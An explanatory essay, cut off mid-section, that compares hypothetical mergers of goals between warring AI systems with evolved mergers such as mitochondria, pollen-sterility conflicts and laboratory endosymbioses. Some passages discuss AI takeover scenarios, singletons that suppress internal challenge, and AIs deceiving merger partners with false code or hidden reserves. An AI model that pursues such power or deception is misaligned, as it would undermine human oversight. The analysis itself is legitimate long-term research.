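# Designed mergers of AI goals compared with evolved mergers in biology

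## What is being compared, and how to measure it

Some writers on the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI) expect many powerful AI systems with different goals to compete for energy, hardware and space. This competition could turn into a war that leaves only one system. Biology also has cases in which many organisms became one. Every animal is made of cells whose ancestors lived singly, and most of those cells contain mitochondria, small structures that supply energy and descend from free-living bacteria. If AI systems fight and then consolidate, are these cases any guide to how they would do it?

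That depends first on what "consolidate" means, because a single surviving AI could result from either a merger or an absorption. In a merger, one agent replaces two or more agents and pursues a compromise between their goals. In an absorption, one agent takes over another's resources and gives the other's goals no weight. Utility functions make the difference exact. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and pursuing a goal then means acting to maximise the expected number. If two AIs have utility functions U₁ and U₂, the simplest compromise is an agent that maximises w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂, with w strictly between 0 and 1. Absorption is the case where w equals 1 or 0. A settlement with w at 0.999 is still a merger, although the weaker party may gain little from it. Counting AI systems before and after the war would not distinguish a merger from an absorption.

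The same distinction applies to cells. A cell that engulfs and digests another has absorbed it. If the engulfed cell survives and keeps dividing inside its host, the result is endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside the cells of another. The biological comparison starts with endosymbiosis.

### Evolutionary transitions in individuality

Biologists call a completed merger an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) lists the standard examples: genes that joined into chromosomes, microbes that formed the complex cell, single cells that formed many-celled bodies, and animals that formed colonies, such as ant colonies.

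Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, define a completed transition by how the old units reproduce: they can replicate only as parts of the whole, and natural selection acts on the whole instead of on each of them. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, adds that little conflict remains inside a true individual. He divides the transition into three overlapping stages: a group forms, something keeps it stable, and it changes from a simple group into a complex one whose parts do different jobs. A group can form without becoming stable.

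Transitions come in two kinds, a distinction that goes back to the biologist David Queller. A fraternal transition joins relatives or copies. The origin of many-celled bodies is the usual example: on Bourke's account, daughter cells stayed attached to the founding cell after it divided, and the result was a clump of clones. An egalitarian transition joins unrelated partners. The complex cell arose this way, from a bacterium and an archaeon (a member of a different group of simple single-celled organisms). The contrast runs through several features, which Queller, in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, set side by side:

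| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Alike and exchangeable | Unlike and not exchangeable |
| Initial advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
| Reproductive division of labour | Yes | No |
| Control of conflicts | Kinship | Mutual dependence |

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a unit that helps its siblings instead of having offspring when b × r(sib) is greater than c × r(off), where b is the number of extra siblings that the help produces, c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and the two r terms are its relatedness to siblings and to offspring. In a clone both r terms equal 1, so the rule becomes b > c. A cell that becomes sterile skin or muscle therefore loses nothing genetically, as long as the clone gains more copies than the cell forgoes. Bourke concludes that conflict played no part in the origin of many-celled bodies. It became a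 danger later, as bodies grew and mutations made some cells differ from the rest.

Unrelated partners have no such common stake, so an egalitarian transition also needs what Rainey describes as aligned reproductive interests and joint heredity. Joint heredity means that both partners have some way to pass into the next generation together.

Rival AIs at the end of a war seem to fit the egalitarian kind, since they have separate origins and goals, and copies of one AI seem to fit the fraternal kind, though neither match is perfect. Clones share an interest because they share genes, whereas copies of an AI share one only if their common goal concerns the world and not the copy itself. If an AI wants a certain disease cured, all its copies want the same thing. But if it wants to control the most computing power itself, each copy wants that control for itself, so their aims are incompatible despite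 their identical code.

The problem with the other match is in the table's last row. In biology, egalitarian partners came to depend on each other because they could do different things for each other. Two rival AIs might have almost the same abilities and differ only in their goals. Their reason to merge would then be to avoid the damage of further fighting, and that reason would last only while each could still hurt the other.

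### Who draws the comparison

One well-known argument for expecting a single final agent relies on social history rather than biology. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one. He pointed out that hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then city-states, then nation states, and that regional alliances and international bodies now stand above the states. If this trend continued far enough, it would lead to a singleton.

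Bostrom also suggested that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could speed the process by showing how dangerous it is to leave global coordination problems unsolved. He pointed out that the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of the two world wars. This is weak evidence for mergers of goals, because war pushed the member states of both bodies to coordinate, but they kept their own governments and aims rather than becoming one agent.

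Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, notes that since the mid-1990s some scientists have suggested that humans may be going through an evolutionary transition in individuality, with society as the new organism. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, thinks this misuses the theory. Selection can build a new kind of individual only in a population of collectives that reproduce, and societies mostly persist or grow without producing daughter societies, even if their members depend on one another more than ever before.

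The objection applies with more force to a single final AI. A singleton has no rivals within reach, so selection has no population of singletons to act on. Rainey similarly says that AI systems that persist and receive updates without leaving descendants can alter the conditions under which people evolve, but stay largely outside full Darwinian individuality. In the strict sense, then, the AI left after a merger would not be an evolutionary individual, however tightly it held together. The two domains still share a problem, because in both, parts that once had separate interests have to stop acting on them. One can ask in each case what makes them stop and how well it works.

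In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, the AI researcher Millidge argues that if coordination becomes easy enough, minds might grow the way organisms did when single cells gave way to many-celled bodies. He calls the result super-minds. To explain why empires do not grow forever, he gives the example of a pharaoh who wants more land and has to send a general, who might prefer to be pharaoh, and then officials, who might prefer to keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Separate AIs could also cooperate in ways that humans can't. They could pass internal states to one another directly rather than through language, and they could read each other's source code and internal representations, which would make deception hard, perhaps impossible. They could also merge, by sharing utility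 functions or by combining the parameters of trained networks. Millidge grants that this growth may lead back to a singleton.

He also describes ways the union might break down. AI minds might join for a purpose and then leave, as the cells of a slime mould gather, reproduce and scatter again. Or part of a super-mind might begin to reproduce independently, which he likens to cancer. Alignment, which means making an AI pursue its intended goals, would then serve the same function as the body's defences. Distance would also make the union harder to maintain, because signals take minutes to cross a structure built around a star and years to reach the nearest other star. A distant colony would therefore need a mind of its own, and how far a super-mind could spread would depend on how long such colonies kept its values.

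Millidge calls much of this speculative, and the talk contains no model or experiment. It also does not distinguish fraternal transitions from egalitarian ones. The pharaoh who sends out a copy of himself is an example of the fraternal kind, while minds with different values that agree to join are an example of the egalitarian kind. The many-celled body is a precedent only for the copies. Millidge describes its origin as bacteria realising that they would do better if they banded together. He no doubt meant this lightly, but on Bourke's account the cells were already complex, and they formed a body by failing to separate rather than by banding together. Slime moulds are closer to the union of distinct minds that Millidge has in mind, since their cells live separately before coming together, but their union is temporary.

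Rainey and Michael Hochberg have also applied the theory of transitions to AI. But their joint article, discussed in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), and Rainey's 2026 paper are both about humans combined with AI, not AIs combined with each other.

### Selection without foresight, design with it

The main weakness of the comparison is that natural selection has no foresight, so it is a mistake to describe bacteria as realising things. Selection aligns the interests of partners through differential reproduction. Unions with less internal conflict leave more descendants and, over many generations, replace the others. Each intermediate form has to survive and reproduce well enough in its own time, even if a temporary loss would lead to a better union later.

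No one sets the terms of an evolved merger either, so neither partner has an agreed share in the result. When the archaeon and the bacterium joined, the archaeon's line gave rise to the nucleus, the regulatory centre of the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genome. Rainey remarks that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees control to the lineage that starts a transition.

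Selection does not guarantee that interests converge. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) models the population genetics of hosts and symbionts that depend on each other. In the model, evolution usually favours exploitation by the symbiont, particularly where each host cell contains many symbionts or where symbionts can move between hosts. The host evolves to exploit the symbiont in return, and the outcome is often a stalemate. The paper is a theoretical preprint, not a survey of real partnerships, but its results count against the assumption that mutual dependence will align two parties' interests.

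AIs could agree on the terms of a merger beforehand. They could set the weights in a joint utility function and then, as Wei Dai has proposed, build a successor AI and hand it their resources. Before the handover they would want verification, which means checking that another agent, or one they have built together, will act as agreed. If verification works, the merger can skip the long half-merged period that cells had to go through. If it fails, one party may hand everything it has to an agent that gives that party's goals no weight, which would be an absorption even if both sides called it a merger.

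Foresight also helps agents cheat, because an agent that can plan a merger can also plan to break it, for example by showing false code or keeping a hidden reserve. A bacterium inside a host may evolve to take more than it gives, but it doesn't plan to do so. Evolved unions have a further advantage, which is that selection tests them in practice over many generations and the bad ones disappear. A designed union might rest on a single inspection made before anyone has seen the merged system run.

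The line between designed and evolved mergers is not always sharp. If the parts of a merged AI can copy themselves, and the copies vary, selection starts again inside the union, and parts that copy themselves at the expense of the rest will spread unless something stops them. This is the serious point in Millidge's remark about cancer.

### Speed, completeness and fragility

With such different processes on the two sides, the comparison needs measures that apply to both, and three will do.

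Speed is measured by the time from the first lasting association (for AIs, the first serious agreement) to the point where the old parties no longer act separately. For living things, it matters whether that time is counted in years or generations. A bacterium that divides once an hour goes through 8,760 generations in a year, while a host that breeds once a month goes through 12, so a union that took only a few years may still have involved many generations of selection. AIs don't need generations to merge, so calendar time is the natural unit for them.

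Completeness is how far separate interests disappear. Wilmsen and Kost offer a good way to grade it. They ask separately whether the parts form one working body and whether they form one line of descent, two questions that people tend to lump together. The Hawaiian bobtail squid and the glowing bacteria it houses form neither, since each can live and reproduce without the other. The slug that slime-mould cells build when food runs short is one working body, but its cells keep their separate lines of descent. The pea aphid and *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside its cells, form both, because they pass down the generations together.

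For AIs, the counterparts are shared operation and shared goals. Two AIs might jointly run a power grid that neither could run alone while each still maximised its own utility function. That arrangement would resemble the slug, but it would not be a merger, which requires the goals themselves to combine. A high degree of cooperation is therefore weak evidence of a merger by itself. *Contextual organismality* discusses a graph by Queller and his colleague Joan Strassmann that places groups by both cooperation and conflict, so a group can score high on both.

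Fragility is how easily the union fails, either because the parties separate or because one part works for itself while the union stays outwardly whole. Wilmsen and Kost give an example of separation. Some bacteria that cannot make every nutrient they need grow in clusters, where they trade for what they lack. The clusters may fall apart once the surroundings supply the missing nutrients. Biologists can test such dependence by removing or replacing one partner and watching what happens to the other. For merged AIs, the equivalent questions are what happens once the threat that drove them together has gone, and whether any part could still copy itself out and start again alone.

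A union can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Bostrom's singleton may contain many kinds of independent agents with very different goals, as a liberal state does, so it can score badly on completeness. Yet he thought it might be stable forever if its surveillance and other security technologies were good enough to stop any challenge from within.

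## Mitochondria: an old merger with conflicts that remain

The union that produced the mitochondrion is one of the most complete egalitarian transitions. Mitochondria cannot live outside a cell, and animals, plants and fungi depend on them. Yet after roughly two billion years together, some of their interests still conflict. In many flowering plants, some mitochondrial genes disable the plant's own pollen, and genes in the nucleus suppress those mitochondrial genes. The cause of this conflict matters for AI because a designed merger might avoid it or reproduce it.

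### From bacterium to organelle

The host was an archaeon related to the Asgard archaea, and the guest was a bacterium, one of the alphaproteobacteria. No cell from the intermediate stages survives, so biologists infer the steps from the genes of living species. Several steps probably overlapped.

Nobody knows how the bacterium got in. The archaeon may have swallowed it as food and failed to digest it, or the two may have lived side by side, each feeding on what the other released, until the archaeon enclosed its neighbour more or less by accident. Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, defends the accidental route, partly because neighbours that fed each other were already partners, while a predator would have had to become one. The Asgard archaea grown in the laboratory fit his account fairly well. They need other microbes around them, and they have protrusions that may help them exchange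 products with those microbes.

Today the mitochondrion uses oxygen to release energy from food and supplies the cell with ATP, a molecule that powers most of its work. The original exchange may have been different. *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* (Chen, Stefely and colleagues, 2026) compared the mitochondrial proteins of eight species, including humans, yeast and the gut parasite *Giardia*, and used them to reconstruct the mitochondrion of the last common ancestor of all living complex cells. That mitochondrion had enzymes for producing energy both with and without oxygen, so the mitochondrion's ancestor could have been useful to its host even where oxygen was scarce.

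The bacterium also lost genes. If a host supplies a nutrient, a mutation that destroys the guest's gene for making it does little harm, so the gene decays. Pieces of bacterial DNA also ended up in the host's chromosomes, and where a gene copied this way worked, the bacterium could lose the original. Free-living bacteria typically have genes for thousands of proteins, while the most gene-rich mitochondrial genome that Chen and colleagues cite has genes for 66. Human mitochondria keep 37 genes, only 13 of which code for proteins.

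A gene that has moved to the nucleus is useful to the mitochondrion only if its protein can get back there. The cell makes the protein outside the mitochondrion, usually with a short sequence at one end that marks it for import, and channels in the mitochondrial membranes pull it in. About 99% of the proteins in human mitochondria now arrive this way. Many of them came from lineages other than that of the original bacterium. Chen and colleagues estimate that, of the ancestral mitochondrion's proteins with a bacterial or archaeal origin, only about 15% came from alphaproteobacteria, though these were the largest single source.

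The last step was joint reproduction. Mitochondria grow and divide inside the cell, pass to the daughter cells when it divides, and have no other way to reproduce. That meets the definition of a completed transition, but mitochondria depend on the cell more than it depends on them. Some single-celled lineages have lost all their mitochondrial DNA, and one species, *Monocercomonoides exilis*, appears to have lost the whole organelle, but no mitochondrion is known to have returned to living on its own.

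### Two meanings of "slow"

People often cite the mitochondrion as proof that mergers in biology are slow. "Slow" could mean that it took a very long time for a successful union to occur, or for the partners to integrate after joining. The evidence for the long wait is much better than the evidence for slow integration.

The most detailed recent dates come from Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (organisms with complex cells). They used a relaxed molecular clock, which estimates ages from the differences between genes, allows the rate of change to vary between lineages, and uses fossils to fix some of the dates. The bacterium's entry into its host leaves no branching point in a family tree, so they looked for gene duplications. Complex cells accumulate duplicated genes far more often than bacteria do, so when genes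 of alphaproteobacterial origin begin to show duplications, the bacterium was probably already inside its host.

Those duplications began about 2.2 billion years ago. The bacterial line had split from its closest known free-living relatives between 2.37 and 2.13 billion years ago, and the last common ancestor of living complex cells lived between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago.

The archaeal line had separated from its known relatives much earlier, between 3.05 and 2.79 billion years ago, so some 600 to 850 million years passed before it formed this union. The union seems to have happened only once. One rival proposal was that the Metamonada, a group of single-celled organisms that includes *Giardia*, got their mitochondrion-like organelles from a separate bacterium. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* tested a prediction of that proposal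 and found the data consistent with a single origin. Lasting unions of this kind are rare, which is why this one took so long to form. Many hosts, including corals and diatoms, house nitrogen-fixing bacteria, but the review *Living together* counts only four cases in which a bacterium inside a complex cell or its ancestor became an organelle.

Integration is harder to time. About 400 to 530 million years passed between 2.2 billion years ago and the last common ancestor, which at one cell division a day would be at least 146 billion generations. This interval is an upper limit on how long integration took, because the common ancestor already had a fully working mitochondrion and nothing shows how long it had been finished. Some of the integration seems to have started early. Kay and colleagues date the duplication behind one part of the protein-import machinery to between 2.24 and 1.99 billion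 years ago, which overlaps with the first signs of the bacterium inside the host. The error range is 250 million years, so we cannot tell from these dates whether integration took a thousand years or a hundred million.

The end date is also uncertain. In *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes*, Sandin, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built a tree from about 76,000 genetically distinct groups and dated the last common ancestor to about 1.78 billion years ago, close to Kay's range. Including one disputed fossil, possibly a red alga, moved the date back to 2.05 billion. In *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis*, Javaux (2025) lists published estimates from 2.39 to 0.95 billion years ago.

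Kay and colleagues conclude from the new dates that the host already had an internal skeleton, internal membranes and at least the beginnings of a nucleus before the bacterium arrived. Speijer has a more basic objection to these dates. He argues that the bacterium had evolved with oxygen and the archaeon had not, so once inside, the bacterium would have produced reactive forms of oxygen that damaged the host's DNA. Mutations would have built up quickly, and selection would have favored genes that repaired the damage. On a molecular clock, this burst of change would look like a long stretch of time. Speijer also asks why, if complex cells existed before mitochondria, biologists have found no descendants of those that never took one in.

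If he is right, the merger itself quickly produced much of the cell's complexity. But his premise is now weaker, because UT Austin's *A Break in a Longstanding Mystery about Origin of Complex Life* reports that some Asgard archaea could use oxygen. The actual host may not have been one of them, but we can no longer assume that it couldn't use oxygen. Chen and colleagues also find that the mitochondrion came late, after the nucleus and the internal skeleton. However, their method relies on branch lengths in gene trees, so a burst of mutation in the host might have distorted their result in the same way.

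### Two younger unions

*Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, a single-celled marine alga, contains a bacterium called UCYN-A that turns nitrogen gas into compounds the alga can use. The alga supplies carbon compounds in return. *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (Coale et al., 2024) showed that the bacterium divides in coordination with the alga's organelles and imports proteins encoded by algal genes. Coale and colleagues classed it as an organelle at an early evolutionary stage and called it the nitroplast. According to *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A*, some of the imported proteins fill gaps left by genes the bacterium has lost.

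The review *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* estimates that the partners have evolved together for about 91 million years. In that time the bacterium has lost its genes for carbon fixation and oxygen-producing photosynthesis, but it keeps a genome of about 1.4 million base pairs (the letters of DNA), compared with fewer than 17,000 in human mitochondria. When researchers supply nitrogen compounds in culture, the alga can still lose its nitroplast and survive.

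*Paulinella*, an amoeba, acquired photosynthesis separately from plants and other algae. Its photosynthetic bodies descend from a bacterium and still have their own genome. *Evolutionary dynamics of the chromatophore genome in three photosynthetic Paulinella species* (Lhee, Ha and colleagues, 2019) reports that this genome has about 979,000 base pairs and 915 predicted genes in one species. The corresponding genomes in plants and most algae have shrunk to between 100,000 and 200,000 base pairs.

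The estimated age of this union depends heavily on the choice of clock model. In *Dating the Origin and Spread of Plastids and Chromatophores*, Pietluch, Mackiewicz and colleagues (2025) ran six clock models on the same proteins. Four put the union before 292 to 266 million years ago, and the other two put it between 118 and 67 million years ago. In *How Really Ancient Is Paulinella Chromatophora?*, Delaye, Valadez-Cano and Pérez-Zamorano (2016) estimated a maximum age of 90 to 140 million years, which favours the younger dates.

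These ages are only upper limits on how long each step took. The nitroplast shows that protein import and coordinated division can appear within 91 million years, long before the guest's genome shrinks to a remnant. Parts of the process may be much faster, since laboratory unions have reached early stages of integration within years. Losing most of the genome seems to be the slow part, and partners can depend on each other well before then.

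### What holds the parts together

Moving genes to the nucleus removed some of the conflict because it left fewer genes in the mitochondrion that could spread while harming the host. A mitochondrial gene spreads when the mitochondria carrying it leave more copies, even if the cell suffers. A gene in the nucleus passes to the next generation only with the host's chromosomes, so a mutation in it that helps mitochondria multiply but harms the cell also reduces its own chances of being passed on.

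The genes that stayed in the mitochondria could still cause trouble, because a cell usually contains many mitochondria. Suppose an animal inherited half its mitochondria from each parent, and one parent's type made twice as many copies as the other's in each round. Its share would rise from 50% to 67% after one round, 80% after two and 89% after three, even if it supplied less energy than the other type.

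In most species, offspring inherit mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother. The mitochondria in each offspring are then nearly identical, so a fast-copying type has no other type to displace, and any harm it does falls on its own carriers. *Selfish genetic elements*, a review of genes that spread at the expense of the organism, notes that biologists widely accept this explanation for single-parent inheritance, although some have challenged it.

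Most many-celled organisms also begin life as a single cell, normally a fertilised egg, so their cells start as near-copies of one another and relatedness stays high. A selfish mutation in a liver cell dies with the animal. A mutation in the egg is copied into every cell, so if it is harmful, the whole offspring suffers and selection can act against it. The egg also passes on the nucleus and the mitochondria together, which gives them the joint heredity that an egalitarian transition requires.

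### Mitochondrial genes that disable pollen

Inheritance through the mother prevents one conflict but creates another. Most flowering plants produce both seeds and pollen. They pass on their nuclear genes through both, but usually pass on their mitochondria only through seeds. A mitochondrial mutation that stops pollen production and frees resources for more seeds can therefore spread. Biologists call the result cytoplasmic male sterility, because mitochondria lie in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus.

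Suppose that in a large population the average plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100. A mitochondrial mutation makes one plant's pollen fail, and the plant uses the resources that would have gone into pollen to produce 120 seeds. All 120 carry its mitochondria, compared with 100 for a normal plant, so the mutation spreads.

The calculation is different for nuclear genes, because each seed gets half of them from each parent. A normal plant passes on the equivalent of 100 full sets, 50 through its seeds and 50 through its pollen. The sterile plant passes on only 60. Sterility would benefit nuclear genes only if it raised the number of seeds above 200. Between 100 and 200 seeds, it helps the mitochondrial genes and harms the nuclear ones.

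This also explains why nuclear genes that counteract sterility evolve. If half the plants become sterile, the remaining hermaphrodites each father an average of 220 seeds instead of 100, as long as there is enough pollen for every plant. A nuclear gene that restored a sterile plant's pollen would then raise its contribution from 60 sets to about 160, even though the plant would produce only 100 seeds again. As the sterility gene becomes more common, selection for a nuclear gene that suppresses it grows stronger.

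*How did a duplicated gene copy evolve into a restorer-of-fertility gene* describes real sterility genes as made of partial copies of ordinary mitochondrial genes, DNA of unknown origin, or both. These genes differ between plant species, which suggests that sterility has evolved many times. Their proteins sit in the mitochondrion's inner membrane, but *Comparative genomic analysis of the compound Brassica napus Rf locus* notes that in most cases nobody knows exactly how they make pollen fail.

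The nuclear genes that bring pollen back are called *restorers of fertility*. Most code for proteins that attach to particular sequences of RNA, the working copy that a cell makes of a gene. The cell imports these proteins into the mitochondrion, where they typically stop the sterility gene's RNA from producing a harmful protein. The import system that keeps the mitochondrion working also delivers proteins that suppress its genes. Each restorer works against a specific kind of sterility, so a new sterility gene may need a new restorer.

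*In vivo functional analysis of a nuclear restorer PPR protein* describes this as an arms race that has apparently gone on for much of the history of flowering plants. Biologists still disagree about how it begins. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Chicken or egg?*, compare the arms-race model, in which restorers evolve in response to sterility genes, with a "pre-adaptation" model, in which the ability to restore fertility comes first. If pre-adaptation is common, restorers for some sterility genes may already have existed when those genes appeared.

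Sometimes the sterility gene and its restorer both spread until every plant in a population has them. All the plants then make pollen, and the conflict stays hidden until someone crosses them with plants that lack the restorer. Aalto, Koelewijn and Savolainen (2013), in *Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Contributes to Hybrid Incompatibility Between Subspecies of Arabidopsis lyrata*, crossed two subspecies of a small rockcress. Almost a quarter of the plants were male-sterile in one set of second-generation hybrids, as were almost half in one of four backcrosses (hybrids crossed with a parent subspecies). A single dominant restorer gene would give about these proportions, because a quarter of the second generation and half of such a backcross would inherit no working copy. *Arabidopsis thaliana*, the standard laboratory plant, also has a hidden sterility system, according to *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic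 Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past* (gynodioecious populations contain both females and hermaphrodites).

In such plants, evolution has suppressed the conflict without ending it. The mitochondrial gene still works and would sterilise the plant again if the restorer disappeared. Anyone who judged the merger by how a healthy population behaves would think it more complete than it is.

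### Cancer among related cells

Cancer is the corresponding failure in a fraternal transition. A body's cells accumulate mutations as they divide. If a mutation lets one cell keep dividing despite the signals that limit division, its descendants multiply to the detriment of the other cells, and selection inside the body favours the descendants that multiply fastest.

Bodies have evolved defences against cancer, including genes that stop damaged cells from dividing or make them self-destruct, and immune cells that destroy some of the damaged cells that remain. A tumour almost always dies with its body, unlike a plant's sterility gene. Because the next generation starts from a single cell, cancer has to start again in each body without keeping what evolved in earlier tumours, while the body's defences are inherited and improve by selection.

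### How the mitochondrion scores

The mitochondrial merger took very roughly 400 to 530 million years at most, counting from the first signs of the bacterium inside its host to the last common ancestor. If Speijer is right about the mutation burst, it could have taken much less time. It would be wrong to compare AI mergers with the whole period and call them faster by that factor.

The merger is very complete by both of the tests that Wilmsen and Kost propose, since host and mitochondrion form one working body and, in nearly all lineages, one line of descent. Only a handful of genes remain separate. They are inherited by a different route from the genes in the nucleus, and in plants this difference is enough to cause a conflict between the two sets of genes over pollen production.

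Mitochondria and their host cells are also very hard to separate, far harder than the nitroplast and its alga. The weakness of their union is internal conflict, which natural selection has contained many times in plants without removing the cause.

That cause could also arise in a merged AI. Suppose the system installs one component on every machine it builds, but a second component only on machines that make robots. If the components vary from copy to copy, versions of the second component that push the system to build more robot-making machines will tend to spread, whatever joint goal the founders agreed on. A designer could prevent this by copying all components by the same route, or by keeping every copy exact.

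## Bacteria placed in new hosts: integration within years

Laboratory unions give the best evidence of how long two organisms need to integrate once one lives inside the other, because biologists could watch them from near the beginning. The dates for the mitochondrion are too rough to show this. In one laboratory union, amoebae came to need their bacteria within 18 months. In another, a fungus adapted to newly injected bacteria over ten rounds of growth, each lasting about six days. Neither union went nearly as far as the mitochondrion, but both show that the early steps don't need millions of years.

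### Amoebae that came to need an infection

In 1966 a bacterial infection spread through the biologist Kwang Jeon's laboratory culture of *Amoeba proteus*, a large single-celled predator. Most of the infected amoebae died. Jeon kept the survivors, and after a few years their descendants could not live without the bacteria. The infected strain became known as xD and its uninfected parent strain as D. The bacteria, which nobody could identify at the time, were called X-bacteria.

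An amoeba usually digests the bacteria it takes in. It encloses them in a small sac and fuses that sac with another one full of digestive enzymes. X-bacteria survive inside their sacs. In *Bacterial endosymbiont-derived lipopolysaccharides and a protein on symbiosome membranes*, Kim, Na and Jeon (1994) present evidence that molecules from the bacterial surface help prevent the two sacs from fusing.

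Jeon's group then repeated the infection deliberately by putting bacteria from xD amoebae into D amoebae. Ahn and Jeon (1979), in *Growth and electron microscopic studies on an experimentally established bacterial endosymbiosis*, found that the bacteria at first multiplied faster than their hosts, reaching their maximum of about 42,000 per amoeba in fewer than ten host generations. To stay at that number, they then had to double only once per host division, so their growth must have slowed to the host's pace.

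Dependence took longer to develop, appearing in newly infected amoebae within 18 months, or about 200 cell generations. However, the bacteria that Ahn and Jeon used had already lived inside amoebae for years and become less harmful. The 18 months are therefore best read as the time a new host needs to adjust to bacteria that have already adapted to living in amoebae. In the original infection, when neither organism had lived with the other before, dependence took a few years.

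The simplest way to test whether the amoebae needed the bacteria was to remove the bacteria with heat. At about 27°C the X-bacteria disappear, apparently because the amoebae digest them. D amoebae grow well at that temperature, but xD amoebae all die within two weeks. The xD strain could simply have become sensitive to heat, so Lorch and Jeon (1980), in *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, injected fresh bacteria into amoebae that had lost theirs. The injections revived the amoebae if given soon enough, but not after they had gone without bacteria for long. Losing the bacteria had not ruined the nuclei, which still worked when the researchers moved them into normal cells.

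In *Nuclear Lethal Effect and Nucleocytoplasmic Incompatibility Induced by Endosymbionts in Amoeba proteus*, Lorch and Jeon (1982) describe a second set of transplants, in the opposite direction. They put nuclei from uninfected amoebae into infected cells whose own nuclei they had removed, then tested the transplanted nuclei after one to ten cell cycles. Within a few divisions, a significant number of these nuclei had changed which cells they were compatible with and had become lethal to the uninfected strain they came from.

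Ten cycles take less than a month at 2.7 days per division. Rare mutations followed by selection could hardly change so many nuclei so quickly, so something in the infected cells probably altered them directly. One candidate is a protein that the bacteria release in large amounts. Pak and Jeon (1997) found in *A Symbiont-Produced Protein and Bacterial Symbiosis in Amoeba proteus* that the protein crosses into the host's cytoplasm and enters the nucleus, though its presence there doesn't prove that it caused the change.

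### An explanation that failed

For some years the amoebae seemed to offer a simple explanation of how one partner becomes unable to leave. The explanation involved an enzyme that makes S-adenosylmethionine (SAM), a molecule that all cells need to attach small chemical groups to DNA, proteins and other molecules. Choi, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *Evidence for Simbiont-induced Alteration of a Host's Gene Expression*, reported that xD amoebae no longer made their usual version of this enzyme because the infection had switched off its gene. Yet the amoebae still had about half the normal enzyme activity.

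Choi and colleagues inferred that the bacteria supplied the rest of the enzyme. On this account, the bacteria first disabled an essential function of the host and then took it over, so an amoeba that lost its bacteria would also lose the enzyme and die.

Only the first half of this account was right. In *Regulation of S-adenosylmethionine synthetase genes in amoebae by bacterial endosymbionts* (2003), Taeck-Joong Jeon found that the amoeba has a second gene for the enzyme. Infection turns the first gene down and the second one up, and the remaining enzyme activity comes from the second gene, not the bacteria. The first gene came back on after he removed the bacteria, so the loss wasn't permanent either.

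Other measurements support this conclusion. The xD amoebae contained about as much SAM as uninfected ones, even after they had lost their bacteria, and adding SAM to the water didn't save them. The first enzyme also fell to a negligible level within four weeks of infection, whereas dependence could take up to 18 months, which suggests that the loss of the enzyme didn't cause it. The bacteria do change how the host uses its genes, but this particular change doesn't explain why the host dies without them. The experiments showed that the host depends on the bacteria, but they didn't find the cause.

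### Bacteria injected into a fungus

The amoebae were infected by accident, but in *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024) chose both partners and put them together by hand. The host was *Rhizopus microsporus*, a fungus that grows as branching threads and reproduces by spores. Some strains naturally house the bacterium *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica* and cannot make spores without it. The team chose a strain that has no such bacteria and makes spores on its own.

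Injecting bacteria into a fungal thread is difficult because the thread has a tough wall and high internal pressure. The team softened the wall with enzymes, pierced it with a needle whose opening was at most a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and pushed the bacteria in at up to 6.5 times atmospheric pressure. Each injection delivered roughly 1 to 30 bacteria, which carried a gene for a fluorescent protein that made them glow under the microscope.

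The researchers first tried *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium with no history of living in fungi. It survived and multiplied quickly, but its cells stayed in clumps. The fungus built cross-walls around the crowded stretches. Bacteria filled the closed compartments and occasionally burst them, while the rest of the fungus grew normally. A test that could detect one infected spore in a million found no *E. coli* in the spores. The union ended within one generation of the fungus, before selection could improve it.

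The fast growth of *E. coli* seems to be part of the reason it did not reach the fungus's spores. The fungus did not consistently wall off the bacteria where they were sparse, so Giger and colleagues suggest that a slower-growing or better-spread strain might have succeeded.

*Mycetohabitans* did better, spreading through the threads without triggering cross-walls and reaching a few of the spores. Some of those spores germinated and grew into new fungi with bacteria throughout, and selection could then act on these fungi.

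### Ten rounds of selection

The team began the next experiment with the spores of a single injected fungus. Using a sorting machine that measured each spore's glow, the team kept only the spores with bacteria. They divided these among ten lines of about 300 spores each, let them grow for about six days, collected the new spores and sorted again. After seven rounds, they kept the three best lines separate, pooled the other seven and ran three more rounds.

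At the start, only 0.01% of the spores contained bacteria, and only 6.3% of these germinated, compared with 63% of the spores without bacteria. By the tenth round, 75% of the spores with bacteria germinated, and the gap had disappeared.

Neither figure is enough alone. A fungus that put bacteria into every spore would still have no future if none of the spores grew, and spores that all grew would be of little use if hardly any carried bacteria. The fitness index therefore multiplies the two:

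fitness index = share of spores with bacteria × share of those spores that germinate

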